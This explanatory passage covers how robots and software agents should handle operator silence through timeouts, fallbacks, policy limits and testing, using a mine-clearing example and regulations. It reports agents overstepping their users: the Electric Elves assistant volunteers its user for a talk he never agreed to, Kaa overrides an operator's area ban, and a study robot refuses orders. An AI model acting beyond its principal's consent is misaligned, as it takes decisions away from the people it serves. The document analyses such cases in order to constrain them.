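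Between June and December 2000, ten people used Electric Elves heavily, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were postponed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes and that its remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. For a small meeting with the user in the office, their model scores deciding alone at 14.8, asking and then deciding at 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely at −277.

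This is good evidence that the old timeout was bad and the new planner was tolerable in daily use. It is weaker evidence of how much the planner improved decisions, because the developers were among the users, gave no error rate for either version, and had no comparison group working without the system. Some people also adapted to Friday by arriving a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

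The planner also decided when to stop accepting offers to give a talk. The costs and response times for this decision were much the same every week, and the developers replaced the planner there with three lines of code that waited for a person and then decided. In three past cases, the planner had stopped accepting offers with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the new code would have stopped with 26%, 20% and 23% left. A mine-clearing team whose operators respond at a steady pace could therefore use one fixed timeout. If response times change a lot during a mission, the team needs at least two or three timeouts, for example one for quiet periods and one for radio calls.

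### When there is a deadline

Friday's model assumed that users who answered were right, and it divided time into steps. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) dropped both assumptions for emergencies in which a decision is useless after a deadline. Its planner treats time as continuous. If the software predicts that a person's decision will do substantial harm, it can also try to resolve the disagreement before acting.

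In one example, people take about three seconds to decide and the software about half a second. The software should leave a decision with a person until 3.6 seconds before the deadline, then take it back and make a quicker but usually poorer choice. Resolving a disagreement takes about nine seconds on average, with wide variation. If a person objects to the software's decision, trying to resolve the disagreement is worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

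Schurr and colleagues then tested the planner in a simulated city fire with six fire engines. It saved more buildings than a policy of always accepting or always rejecting the human decisions the software objected to. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. But the human was simulated too, and the researchers assumed that half the software's objections were useful. The experiment therefore tests the planning method, not how well real commanders and software would settle a dispute in a few seconds.

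When the robot has a deadline, the timeout must leave enough time for the fallback. Suppose the mine-clearing robot must leave the lane before the tide turns, and its fallback, marking the object and driving round it, takes four minutes. With ten minutes left, it can use the normal timeout of 3.3 minutes. With six minutes left, it can wait only two, and with four left, it should start the fallback without asking.

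### Repeated extensions

Friday's 50 postponements came from a rule that looked reasonable each time it was applied, and a robot that sends reminders can make the same mistake. Suppose that when the timeout expires, a reminder would reach half of the operators who missed the original request. The best additional wait is then 2.2 minutes and the expected saving is about 1.3 minutes, so a reminder seems worth sending if its burden is equivalent to less time than that saving.

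If the operator still doesn't answer, the chance that they have seen neither message is 87.5%, the same as before the reminder, so the robot keeps sending reminders. The error is in assuming that every reminder reaches half of those who missed the last one, because an operator who has missed three messages may well have left the desk.

The simplest protection is a cap like the one in Friday's model. The mine-lane rule could allow one reminder and one extension, with a single clock running from the first request. The extension could require evidence that an answer is coming, such as the operator opening the picture. Pressing "seen" would not be enough, because it only silences the alert.

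### Late answers and withdrawn questions

An answer that arrives after the timeout can still be useful. If the robot has marked the object and the operator answers late, but before the landing, that it is harmless, the team can remove the mark and spare the landing force a detour. The late answer must meet the same standard as one that came in time. Being reversible is another advantage of marking. If the robot has already driven past the object on a guess, a late answer that it is a mine can only be used to warn the others.

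How long an answer stays valid depends on the question. An oil drum will still be an oil drum three minutes later, but another robot may have entered a lane that was clear. The system can therefore keep the operator's identification but have the robot recheck its route before moving. In their letters to Markey, two self-driving companies describe some protection against old advice. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, and Zoox's check on remote guidance also covers advice based on an outdated picture.

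Each answer should include the number of its request, so that a late reply about one rock can't clear the next object in the queue. When an answer is late, the operator also needs to know that and what the robot has done. Otherwise someone who pressed "harmless" may believe the lane is open when the map shows a mine. If an answer arrives at almost the same moment as the timeout, the robot has to record one outcome and ignore the other, or it may start driving round an object and then turn back towards it.

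A robot can also stop needing an answer while it waits. According to Waymo's letter, this happens with most of its cars' requests, partly because the cars may ask as a precaution even when they can confidently proceed. A car also keeps watching the road, so it may see a blocked lane clear or a parked van drive off. A mine won't move, but a second look may show whether the object is one.

The robot can withdraw a question that the operator hasn't started on. Once the operator has started, the request should stay on the screen with a note that the robot no longer needs an answer. If the request vanished and another took its place, the operator could press "harmless" for the wrong object. An answer to a withdrawn question is still evidence, so if the robot decides that an object is harmless and the operator then answers "mine", the robot should stop and treat the object as uncleared.

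Withdrawals also make it harder to measure response times. The questions that robots settle for themselves are probably the easier ones, so those left for operators may take longer to answer than the average request. If a team improves its classifier, operators' average answer time could therefore rise even though they are working as fast as before.

### Lost connections

If the robot has no connection, the operator can't answer, and waiting is worthwhile only if the link is likely to return soon. The robot therefore needs to distinguish a broken link from an operator who hasn't replied. The operator's station can send a regular signal, and the robot can start the fallback for a lost link as soon as several signals in a row fail to arrive. The timer has to run on the robot, because a message announcing the timeout couldn't reach it over a broken link.

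Aurora's letter sets a good general standard. If a specialist doesn't respond, for whatever reason, the truck must remain safe without them, for example by pulling off the freeway. Other letters in the set describe what the cars do when they lose their connection. Motional's car moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Waymo's can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

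A fallback that starts only when the link fails gives no protection when the link works but the staff are overwhelmed, which is roughly what happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. None of the seven companies' letters gives a timeout for an unanswered request.

When the link returns, each robot should check which of its saved questions still need an answer and send only those, with the time of each picture. Some questions will have expired, and the robot may have settled others with a second look, so sending them all would give the operator a needless backlog.

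## Letting the robot decide within policy limits

Under the mine-lane rule, the robot marks the object whenever a request times out, whatever the operator is doing. Kaa (short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy"), the component that IHMC added to KAoS, could choose between fallbacks. *Kaa* (2005) introduced it with a demonstration from the naval mine-clearing research. When the operator didn't answer in time, Kaa was authorized to let the robot mark the object as a mine and move on, or to extend the timeout up to a set maximum.

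### Who may change what a robot is allowed to do

Kaa did not automatically have the last word. For each kind of adjustment, a policy could set one of four arrangements:

- Kaa decides alone.
- A person decides alone.
- A person gets the first chance to decide, and Kaa decides if they don't.
- Kaa gets the first chance to decide, and a person decides if it doesn't settle the matter.

The unanswered request in the mine lane falls under the third arrangement. The other arrangements would suit different decisions in the same mission. Kaa could decide alone whether a robot takes a second picture while it waits, since little can go wrong. Only a person should decide to switch off the ban on passing uncleared objects. Kaa could review extension requests first, granting the routine ones and referring a request to the commander when the delay threatens the landing.

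The third arrangement resembles Scerri and colleagues' strategy of asking a person and then deciding. Their program, Friday, decided what to do about a meeting. Kaa instead decides what a robot may or must do, and the robot then acts within the new limits.

### How Kaa compares its options

Kaa compared its options with an *influence diagram*, a drawing of a decision that a program can use in calculations. Its nodes represent choices, uncertain facts and the value of the result, and its arrows show which nodes affect which. An arrow from a fact to a choice means the decision-maker will know that fact when choosing. The program calculates each option's *expected utility*, the sum of the values of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest.

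A diagram for the invented case needs one choice, made when the timeout of 3.3 minutes passes. The result depends on whether the object is a mine and whether the operator has seen the request. Kaa can't observe either, but it can observe whether anyone has opened the picture. Suppose an operator who has opened it answers at a rate of one a minute and calls 1% of mines harmless, as before. The table gives the expected penalty from the timeout on, so the lowest number marks the best option.

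| Option | No sign of the operator | Operator has opened the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the object and move on | 7 | 7 |
| Wait two more minutes, then mark it | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Declare it harmless | 300 | 300 |

With no sign of the operator, there is an 87.5% chance that they never saw the request. Extending the timeout would mostly waste time, so Kaa would mark the object. If the operator has the picture open, the expected penalty of waiting falls by nearly half, so Kaa would extend the timeout.

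A fixed rule that extends the timeout once if the picture is open would make the same two choices. An influence diagram is more useful when many facts matter at once, such as the tide, the number of open requests, and how many other robots need the lane, but someone has to supply a probability for each of them. Kaa's developers left measuring its performance to future work, so nobody knows whether it chose better than a short list of rules would have. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because in Electric Elves three lines of code replaced the planner for one decision and did about as well.

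### Limits on Kaa

Johnson and colleagues describe Kaa's adjustments as limited and consistent with the policies people have set. They give two examples from a project on security robots. In one, an operator had closed an area to robots. When Kaa detected a fire there, it overrode the ban once, for robots that could help. In the other, people had written a separate set of policies for each of the US government's threat levels, which ran from green to red, and Kaa switched sets when the level changed.

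Kaa has much less to decide in the second example, because people chose every permission beforehand and a government office announced the level. In the first example, Kaa itself had to determine that an emergency existed, so a faulty smoke sensor could have sent robots into a closed area. Restricting the override to one occasion at least limits the damage, because the ban returns automatically.

The program needs limits separate from its weighing of penalties. Suppose earlier marks have left a single gap in the mine lane, and the team sets the penalty for wrongly closing it at 500. Marking an object in the gap then has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 500 = 350, compared with 300 for declaring it harmless. A program that only compared these two figures would send the robot past an object with a 30% chance of being a mine. A commander under fire might accept that risk, but the decision should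 be the commander's. A policy that removes "harmless" from Kaa's options forces the robot to hold and call someone.

The figure of 500 would also be a guess, probably made in an office months earlier. Such calculations become less trustworthy as the stakes rise, because people have the least practice estimating the largest penalties.

### Why "mine" is easier to delegate than "harmless"

The two possible mistakes differ in more than the size of the penalty.

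| | Marking a harmless object as a mine | Declaring a mine harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty in the invented case | 7 | 300 |
| How long anyone can correct it | Until the landing force takes the detour | Until a vessel reaches the mine |
| What is likely to reveal it | A late answer or a diver's inspection | An explosion |
| Who bears the harm | A landing force that loses time | The crew of a landing craft |

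Both mistakes can be corrected on the map, but someone may notice a marked object and check it, whereas nobody has a reason to look again at one recorded as harmless. It also matters that the people at risk, such as the crew of a landing craft, didn't write the rule, can't see the robot's score, and will probably never learn that the operator didn't answer.

Even the safer decision needs limits, because its effects add up. Suppose the operator is out of reach for an hour and the robots mark 20 objects like the one in the invented case. About 14 of those marks would be needless, for a total penalty of 140. Together, the marks may also close the lane, although each was the right choice by itself. The policy should cap how many marks the robots may make without an answer from the operator. After five marks, for example, the next robot would wait outside the lane until a person has reviewed the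 map. The policy should also forbid Kaa from placing any mark that closes the last gap.

Sometimes neither answer to a robot's question is safe. A driverless car at a traffic signal that is out can hit someone if it goes and block an ambulance if it stays. In such cases, a company can more easily let the car make a small manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling over before the junction, than let it decide whether to go or stay.

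### Does a timeout turn silence into consent?

The usual defense of letting the robot proceed after a timeout is that whoever approved the rule chose in advance what would happen if no answer came, and the robot only carries out that choice. This is a reply to critics who could object that the system acts as though someone had agreed, and so makes the operator responsible for something they never saw.

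The reply succeeds for marking because the robot gains no new permission when nobody answers. The mine-lane rule never blocks marking, and whatever it does block stays blocked without an answer. The robot asked only because an answer might have spared the landing force a detour.

The reply is much weaker when the operator's silence permits something that was banned. Suppose the rule let the robot treat the object as harmless unless the operator objected within 3.3 minutes. The operator in the timeout calculation answers 77% of requests by then, and about 24% of mines would draw no objection. The expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.24 × 1,000, or about 71, before counting the wait. Under the existing rule it is 3.9. Someone could also approve the dangerous rule in advance, so advance approval isn't enough to make a rule acceptable.

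Whoever grants the permission also needs to know how often the robot will use it. A commander may agree to "the robot decides if the operator can't answer" expecting this to happen once or twice, but in the invented case it happens with nearly one request in four. Something similar happened in Electric Elves, where Tambe had agreed to use Friday but not to give the talk it volunteered him for. A team can narrow the gap between what the commander accepts and what the robot does by showing the commander the results of an exercise, and by making the permission expire at the end of the mission.

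The log should record an object as "marked, no answer" when the robot decided without a reply from the operator, and as "confirmed" only when the operator made the judgement. Otherwise, an investigator would find a record of human approval for every object in the lane.

### Approval and veto

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ways of sharing control between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale. At one of the middle levels, the computer carries out its proposal only if the person approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the proposal within a limited time. Design guidance later included similar rankings. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a US aviation standard for designing equipment around its users, lists levels of automation from high to low.

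The mine-lane rule occupies several levels at once, depending on the object and the action.

| Action | Arrangement | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear an object whose score lies between the limits | Acts only if approved | The object stays uncleared |
| Mark an object whose score lies between the limits | Acts unless vetoed in time | The robot marks it |
| Mark an object above the upper limit | Acts without asking | The robot marks it |
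| Pass an object below the lower limit | Acts without asking | The robot drives past |

Giving the whole robot a single level would hide these differences. A buyer told that "a human approves every doubtful clearance" might not realize that the last row involves no human.

Requiring approval is a problem when a naval robot has lost every link, because it can't receive the approval it needs to go and restore the radio network. It would stay where it was, and the network would stay down. The team could let such a robot return without asking to the last place where it had a signal. This is fairly safe to allow in advance because the robot has already travelled the route.

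### Experiments with robots that take the initiative

*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) opens with a robot that has worked out how to save a mission but can't reach its leader for permission. The experiment tested a milder problem, in which the leader was present but busy. Ten students with no experience of robots played the leader of a space mission. They searched a room for boxes and solved the multiplication problems inside, which represented measuring rocks. At the same time, they directed a simulated Pioneer robot by voice to a spot with a good radio signal. The robot had to send the results from there before the four-minute run ended.

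Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could act on its own. The second robot set each goal's priority by multiplying its importance by its urgency. Obeying the leader always had the same priority, while finding a signal and sending the results grew more urgent as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot began to look for a signal unprompted, and after 195 seconds it started the transmission. If an order then conflicted with what it was doing, it could refuse and explain why.

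| Average per student | Robot that only obeyed | Robot that could act |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems solved | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |

The difference in transmissions is large and consistent. The students also gave about a third fewer commands, so the robot took up less of their attention. The gain in correct answers could easily have arisen by chance among ten people.

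Nine of the ten students gave an order that the robot refused, yet on a nine-point scale the students rated both robots about equally disobedient, at 4.6 and 4.7. They gave the robot that could act higher ratings for being helpful and for being like a member of the team. Its explanations may have improved its ratings, but every robot of this type gave them, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

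The robot's initiative was also always useful. Everyone knew that the results had to go out before the deadline, and only the robot could sense the signal. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a follow-up on "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's own decisions would harm the mission. People who had watched a robot mark their only lane as mined might be less forgiving. The mine-lane rule also only needs the robot to act when the operator doesn't answer, which is a much smaller step than refusing an order.

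Drone researchers have compared requiring the operator's approval (*management by consent*) with letting the operator veto (*management by exception*). Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise varying numbers of simulated drones searching for targets. Management by consent clearly outperformed both management by exception and manual control, plausibly because approving each step kept people informed without making them do all the work.

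In a later simulation, one operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit, with one of four levels of automated help. Management by exception came out best on several measures, but operators who used it showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's choice without checking it enough. When the display didn't show how uncertain its predictions were, operators also tended to treat all of them as equally likely, which would make it hard to tell when to veto the robot's decisions.

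A veto doesn't remove the need for attention either. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimates how many drones one person can supervise, accounting for the time drones spend waiting for that person. Drones wait partly because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realize that one needs help. Even with management by exception, which should shorten queues, waiting cut the estimated capacity by 36%. If the same proportion held in the mine lane, a team that had planned on 20 robots per operator would have to reduce that to about 13.

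These experiments support delegating a decision to the robot when its action is useful and people understand the action's purpose. They don't support a general preference for letting the robot act unless someone vetoes it over making it wait for approval. Requiring approval is still better for clearing mines, because working faster on average doesn't make up for passing a mine when nobody vetoes the robot's decision.

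### Military rules on acting without an operator

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (25 January 2023) makes a distinction similar to that between approval and veto. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its release for use. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, when a request for an operator's approval might come too late.

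The directive also covers engagements that a weapon can't complete within the time and area the commander and operator intended. The weapon must then end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing, so it can't carry on if the operator doesn't respond.

The current (2023) text is less specific about lost communications than the 2012 version, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing and engaging new targets by themselves if the link failed or deteriorated. The 2023 version has no such clause and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. The practical change may be small, because a weapon that started choosing its own targets after losing its link would fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review unless an exception applied.

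The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a robot that only finds and marks mines. It would still be good to borrow its requirement that operators' screens clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. A confirmation request meets this requirement by showing the time left and the fallback.

### Civilian rules in Europe and the United States

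Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a veto design could probably comply if the operator has a realistic chance to use the veto. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This is the same precaution as using a second operator in the mine lane.

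These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars largely to separate vehicle legislation, so neither a naval mine-clearing robot nor a robotaxi comes directly under Article 14.

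The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses the problem of an absent operator more directly. It covers machines such as self-driving warehouse carts, but not road vehicles or machinery built specially for military use. An autonomous mobile machine that needs a supervisor must alert that person to dangerous situations that call for intervention, and it must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This amounts to a compulsory safe hold, though the supervisor may not be looking at the screen even when the function is active.

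In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) found that the delay on the connection between vehicles and remote staff varied among the seven self-driving companies, and concluded that each was deciding for itself how much delay is unsafe. On 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced that he was preparing a bill to set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, connection delay, and company reporting. These standards are only proposed, and the announcement includes no timeout or fallback for an unanswered request. A car could meet a strict limit on connection delay and still wait for minutes at a junction because remote staff were busy with other cars.

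## Testing the whole chain before and during use

Even if each part of a system passes its own test, the whole system can do worse with an operator than without one. In the invented case, the whole sequence from question to fallback must have a lower expected penalty than the 7 for marking the object at once. The table gives the total expected penalty for the object with a 0.3 chance of being a mine, using the best timeout in each case. As in the timeout calculation, the operator calls 1% of mines harmless and the robot acts on a single answer.

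| Part of the penalty | 20% of requests unseen, timeout 3.3 minutes | 40% unseen, timeout 2.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mines that the operator calls harmless | 2.31 | 1.63 |
| Marking the object when no answer comes | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Waiting | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Total | 6.63 | 7.57 |

The classifier and the operator's accuracy are the same in both columns. The loss from operator errors is lower in the second column only because operators answer fewer requests, so a team that tracked only this loss would think the system had improved. Asking stops being worthwhile once operators fail to see more than about 27% of requests.

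Small declines can also add up. If 25% of requests go unseen instead of 20%, the total is 6.9, and it is also 6.9 if operators instead call 1.1% of mines harmless. If both happen, the total is 7.1, and the robot would do better not to ask about this object. If one team tested the alerts and another tested the operators' accuracy, each could report an acceptable result without finding this problem.

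The team should calculate the total at several scores, because asking can have a bad total for one object and still be the better choice for another. For an object with a 1% chance of being a mine, the total is about 7.2 for asking, even with 40% of requests unseen, and 9.9 for marking it. If asking does badly only at the higher scores, the team can lower the upper limit for asking.

### What to measure

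Each of these figures can mislead when a team reports it alone.

| Measure | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Uncertain objects for which the robot sent no request | Whether anyone would have answered |
| Requests per hour | Whether a drop comes from a better classifier or an overconfident one |
| Share of requests missed | How long robots stood idle, since a longer timeout lowers the share |
| Average time to answer | The requests that nobody answered |
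| Accuracy of answers | Errors on rare types: if 1% of objects are mines, an operator who calls everything harmless is 99% accurate |
| Share of requests ending in each fallback | Where it happened: five marks in open water count the same as five across the only lane |
| Harm after each outcome | Rare disasters, which a short quiet period can't rule out |

The first measure is the hardest to collect because the robot makes no request that the team can count. The team therefore needs objects whose identity it already knows. Suppose it lays 1,000 dummy mines in a practice lane. The classifier scores 20 of them below the lower limit, so the robot passes those without asking and asks about the other 980. Operators answer 77% of the requests in time and call the mine harmless in 1% of those answers, so the robot passes about eight more. It has passed about 28 mines in total, but the request log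 contains only about eight of them.

Another useful figure is the share of remote sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) requested from the seven self-driving companies in letters of 3 February. In the mine lane, if the robot would otherwise mark an object, only the answer "harmless" changes the outcome. If few answers change the outcome, the robot is probably asking about too many likely mines.

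The letters also included a question about how long vehicles wait before a person starts working on their request. The later report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey instead compares connection delays, which average from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way. In the invented case, answers that arrive before the timeout take 53 seconds on average, so a 300-millisecond delay would be less than 1% of that time.

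### Six tests and their pass conditions

| Test | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | Lays 60 dummy mines of designs left out of the training data | The robot asks about or marks every one |
| Busy operators | Runs full shifts with radio calls, charts and the usual share of rocks | Asking costs less in total than marking, and performance on the primary task stays above a level set beforehand |
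| Surge | Blinds the sonar of all twenty robots at once | No robot blocks the lane or passes an uncleared object, and every urgent request gets an answer within three minutes |
| Lost link | Cuts the connection just after a robot has asked | The robot starts its fallback without a message from the operator's station |
| Late answer | Holds an answer back until after the timeout | The system applies the answer to the right object and tells the operator what the robot has already done |
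| Wrong answer | Sends "harmless" for a known mine with a score of 0.3 | The robot asks a second person before it passes the object |

The surge test shows how safeguards can interact. An operator who needs 45 seconds per request can answer only four requests before the 3.3-minute timeouts expire, so 16 robots use their fallback. If the policy caps unanswered marks at five, the other 11 robots have to wait outside the lane until someone reviews the map. A team that tested the timeout and the cap separately might miss this interaction.

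The wrong-answer test checks only that one wrong answer can't by itself cause a failure, as one did for the Waymo in Austin. The team should also combine some tests, because a storm that stirs up silt can break the radio link too, and a robot may handle either problem alone but not both at once.

The results apply only to the version the team tested. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident in a company's fix when Waymo had apparently failed twice to fix its school bus problem. He adds that if those violations were new behaviour, the company's earlier safe miles came from different software and hadn't predicted how the new version would drive. A mine-clearing team should rerun all six tests after a new classifier, a new alert or a change in staffing, since any of these can change the total.

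### How many known mines a test needs

If an operator judges 300 known mines without an error, the team can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. The calculation above assumed a 1% miss rate, and its margin was already small.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good operators. Someone who misses 0.5% of mines, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake. A test with 1,000 mines that allows up to four misses gives slightly better assurance, and the same person passes it 44% of the time. Letting people repeat the shorter test until they pass would weaken it. An operator with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three.

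The mix of mines and operators also matters. If the 300 mines include 60 of each of five types, a perfect result shows only that the miss rate for each type is below about 5%. The same limit applies to the 60 unfamiliar dummies in the table of tests. If 30 operators judge ten mines each, an operator who misses one mine in ten on average still has a 35% chance of a perfect score.

These numbers are hard to get from live requests. At 60 requests an hour, if one object in 100 is a mine, operators would need 500 hours to see 300 mines, and often nobody would know which objects were mines.

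### Adding known items to live work

Airports deal with this problem through *threat image projection*, which adds images of prohibited items to scans of real bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how it works. If the screeners reading the scans don't report the item within a set time, they get a message that they missed it. They also get a message when they find the item or raise an alarm about a bag without one.

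In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added an item to 2.9% of bags. After finding an added item, the screener had to check the bag again without it, in case the bag also held a real threat.

To check whether the scores reflected real skill, the researchers compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected items had nearly 50% higher odds of success in the covert tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones.

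Seeded items are therefore useful for comparing operators or detecting a decline, but a team shouldn't use the seeded miss rate directly in its cost calculation. If operators miss 1% of seeded mines but 2% of real ones, the total for the 0.3 object is about 8.8 instead of 6.6.

Part of the gap may come from images that are too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners a selection from 600 projected images. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out simple bags had a larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten percentage points, and a real smuggler would probably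 choose a cluttered bag. For the mine lane, seeded pictures should be as murky as those the robots send.

Operators may also come to recognize the seeded items. Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to distinguish strong screeners from weak ones by their scores. A reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, required 93 images per person at first and 189 by the end. For decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 214 images on average.

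The airport data can't show whether seeding makes screeners better at finding threats, because there was no comparison group without it. Becker and colleagues' experiment with students is still the better evidence for that. But seeding can reveal problems that a short test would miss. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of projected items in which, when workload was high, detection fell after ten minutes, slightly at first and then faster. A five-minute trial of the mine-lane interface would end before such a decline began.

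Seeding also adds work. With one seeded request for every ten real ones, an operator who gets 60 real requests an hour has to answer 66, and the mean wait in the simple queue model rises from 135 seconds to about 212. At that rate, collecting 300 seeded answers would take 50 hours. Sending seeded requests only in quiet periods avoids the delay, but measures only how accurate operators are when they aren't busy.

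A seeded picture tests only the operator. It bypasses the classifier, so it can't reveal mines that the robot passes without asking. The team also needs covert tests, with dummy mines in a practice lane and operators who don't know which objects are dummy mines. Buser and colleagues also want airports to keep covert tests, partly because screeners who meet only projected threats may assume a bag is safe as soon as the system shows that it holds no projected item.

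### Records for an investigator

To explain a wrong answer like the one in Austin, an investigator has to reconstruct what the operator saw and was doing at the time. For each request, the mine-clearing team needs to keep:

- the classifier's scores and version, and the policies in force at the time
- the picture as it appeared on the operator's screen, including any outline or guess from the robot
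- the times when the robot asked, the request reached the station, the operator opened it, the answer came and the timeout expired
- who answered, how many requests were open and what other work that person was doing
- the answer, what the robot did next and any later evidence of what the object was

The clocks on the robot and at the station have to agree. If they are ten seconds apart, a late answer can look like one the robot ignored.

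The robot should also keep a picture and a score for every object it passes without asking. Otherwise the most dangerous failures leave no record. Koopman suggests that self-driving companies ask whether they would learn of their cars' traffic violations before the public did. In the mine lane, divers could inspect a random sample of the objects that robots cleared without asking.

California requires companies testing autonomous cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and to keep it for three years. That wouldn't be enough for a robot that asks an operator for help, because it may wait 3.3 minutes for an answer and a 30-second record could begin long after it asked. A rule that applies only to collisions also wouldn't have covered the Austin case, because nobody crashed.

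### Standards for remote assistance

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance in November 2023. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance and found that its policies and practices followed the best practice. The auditors reviewed training and spent several days watching operations. The announcement, made about a month before the blackout, includes no figures for wrong answers or missed requests. An audit of procedures can't predict how well staff will cope with a surge in requests unless the audit includes a surge. In his letters, Markey criticizes the consortium's document for failing to identify risks that remote assistance could introduce.

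California went further on 28 April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules for autonomous vehicles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls this the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless cars, the safety case must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, the response times, the average and maximum connection delays, and how the company tested whether its operations can cope with those delays. It must also explain how the company tests its plans for incidents, for example through simulations or dry runs.

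These requirements would give a regulator much of what it needs to judge a system like the one in the mine lane. But the safety case list sets no maximum wait for a car's request and doesn't include the share of wrong answers. By contrast, the rules require staff to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

The DMV also requires monthly reports on immobilized driverless cars, including how long each one was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another. These details would help reveal a surge, but a car counts as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Most of Waymo's long stops in the San Francisco blackout probably wouldn't count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. To detect a similar surge, the DMV would also need reports of long waits that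 end without a retrieval.
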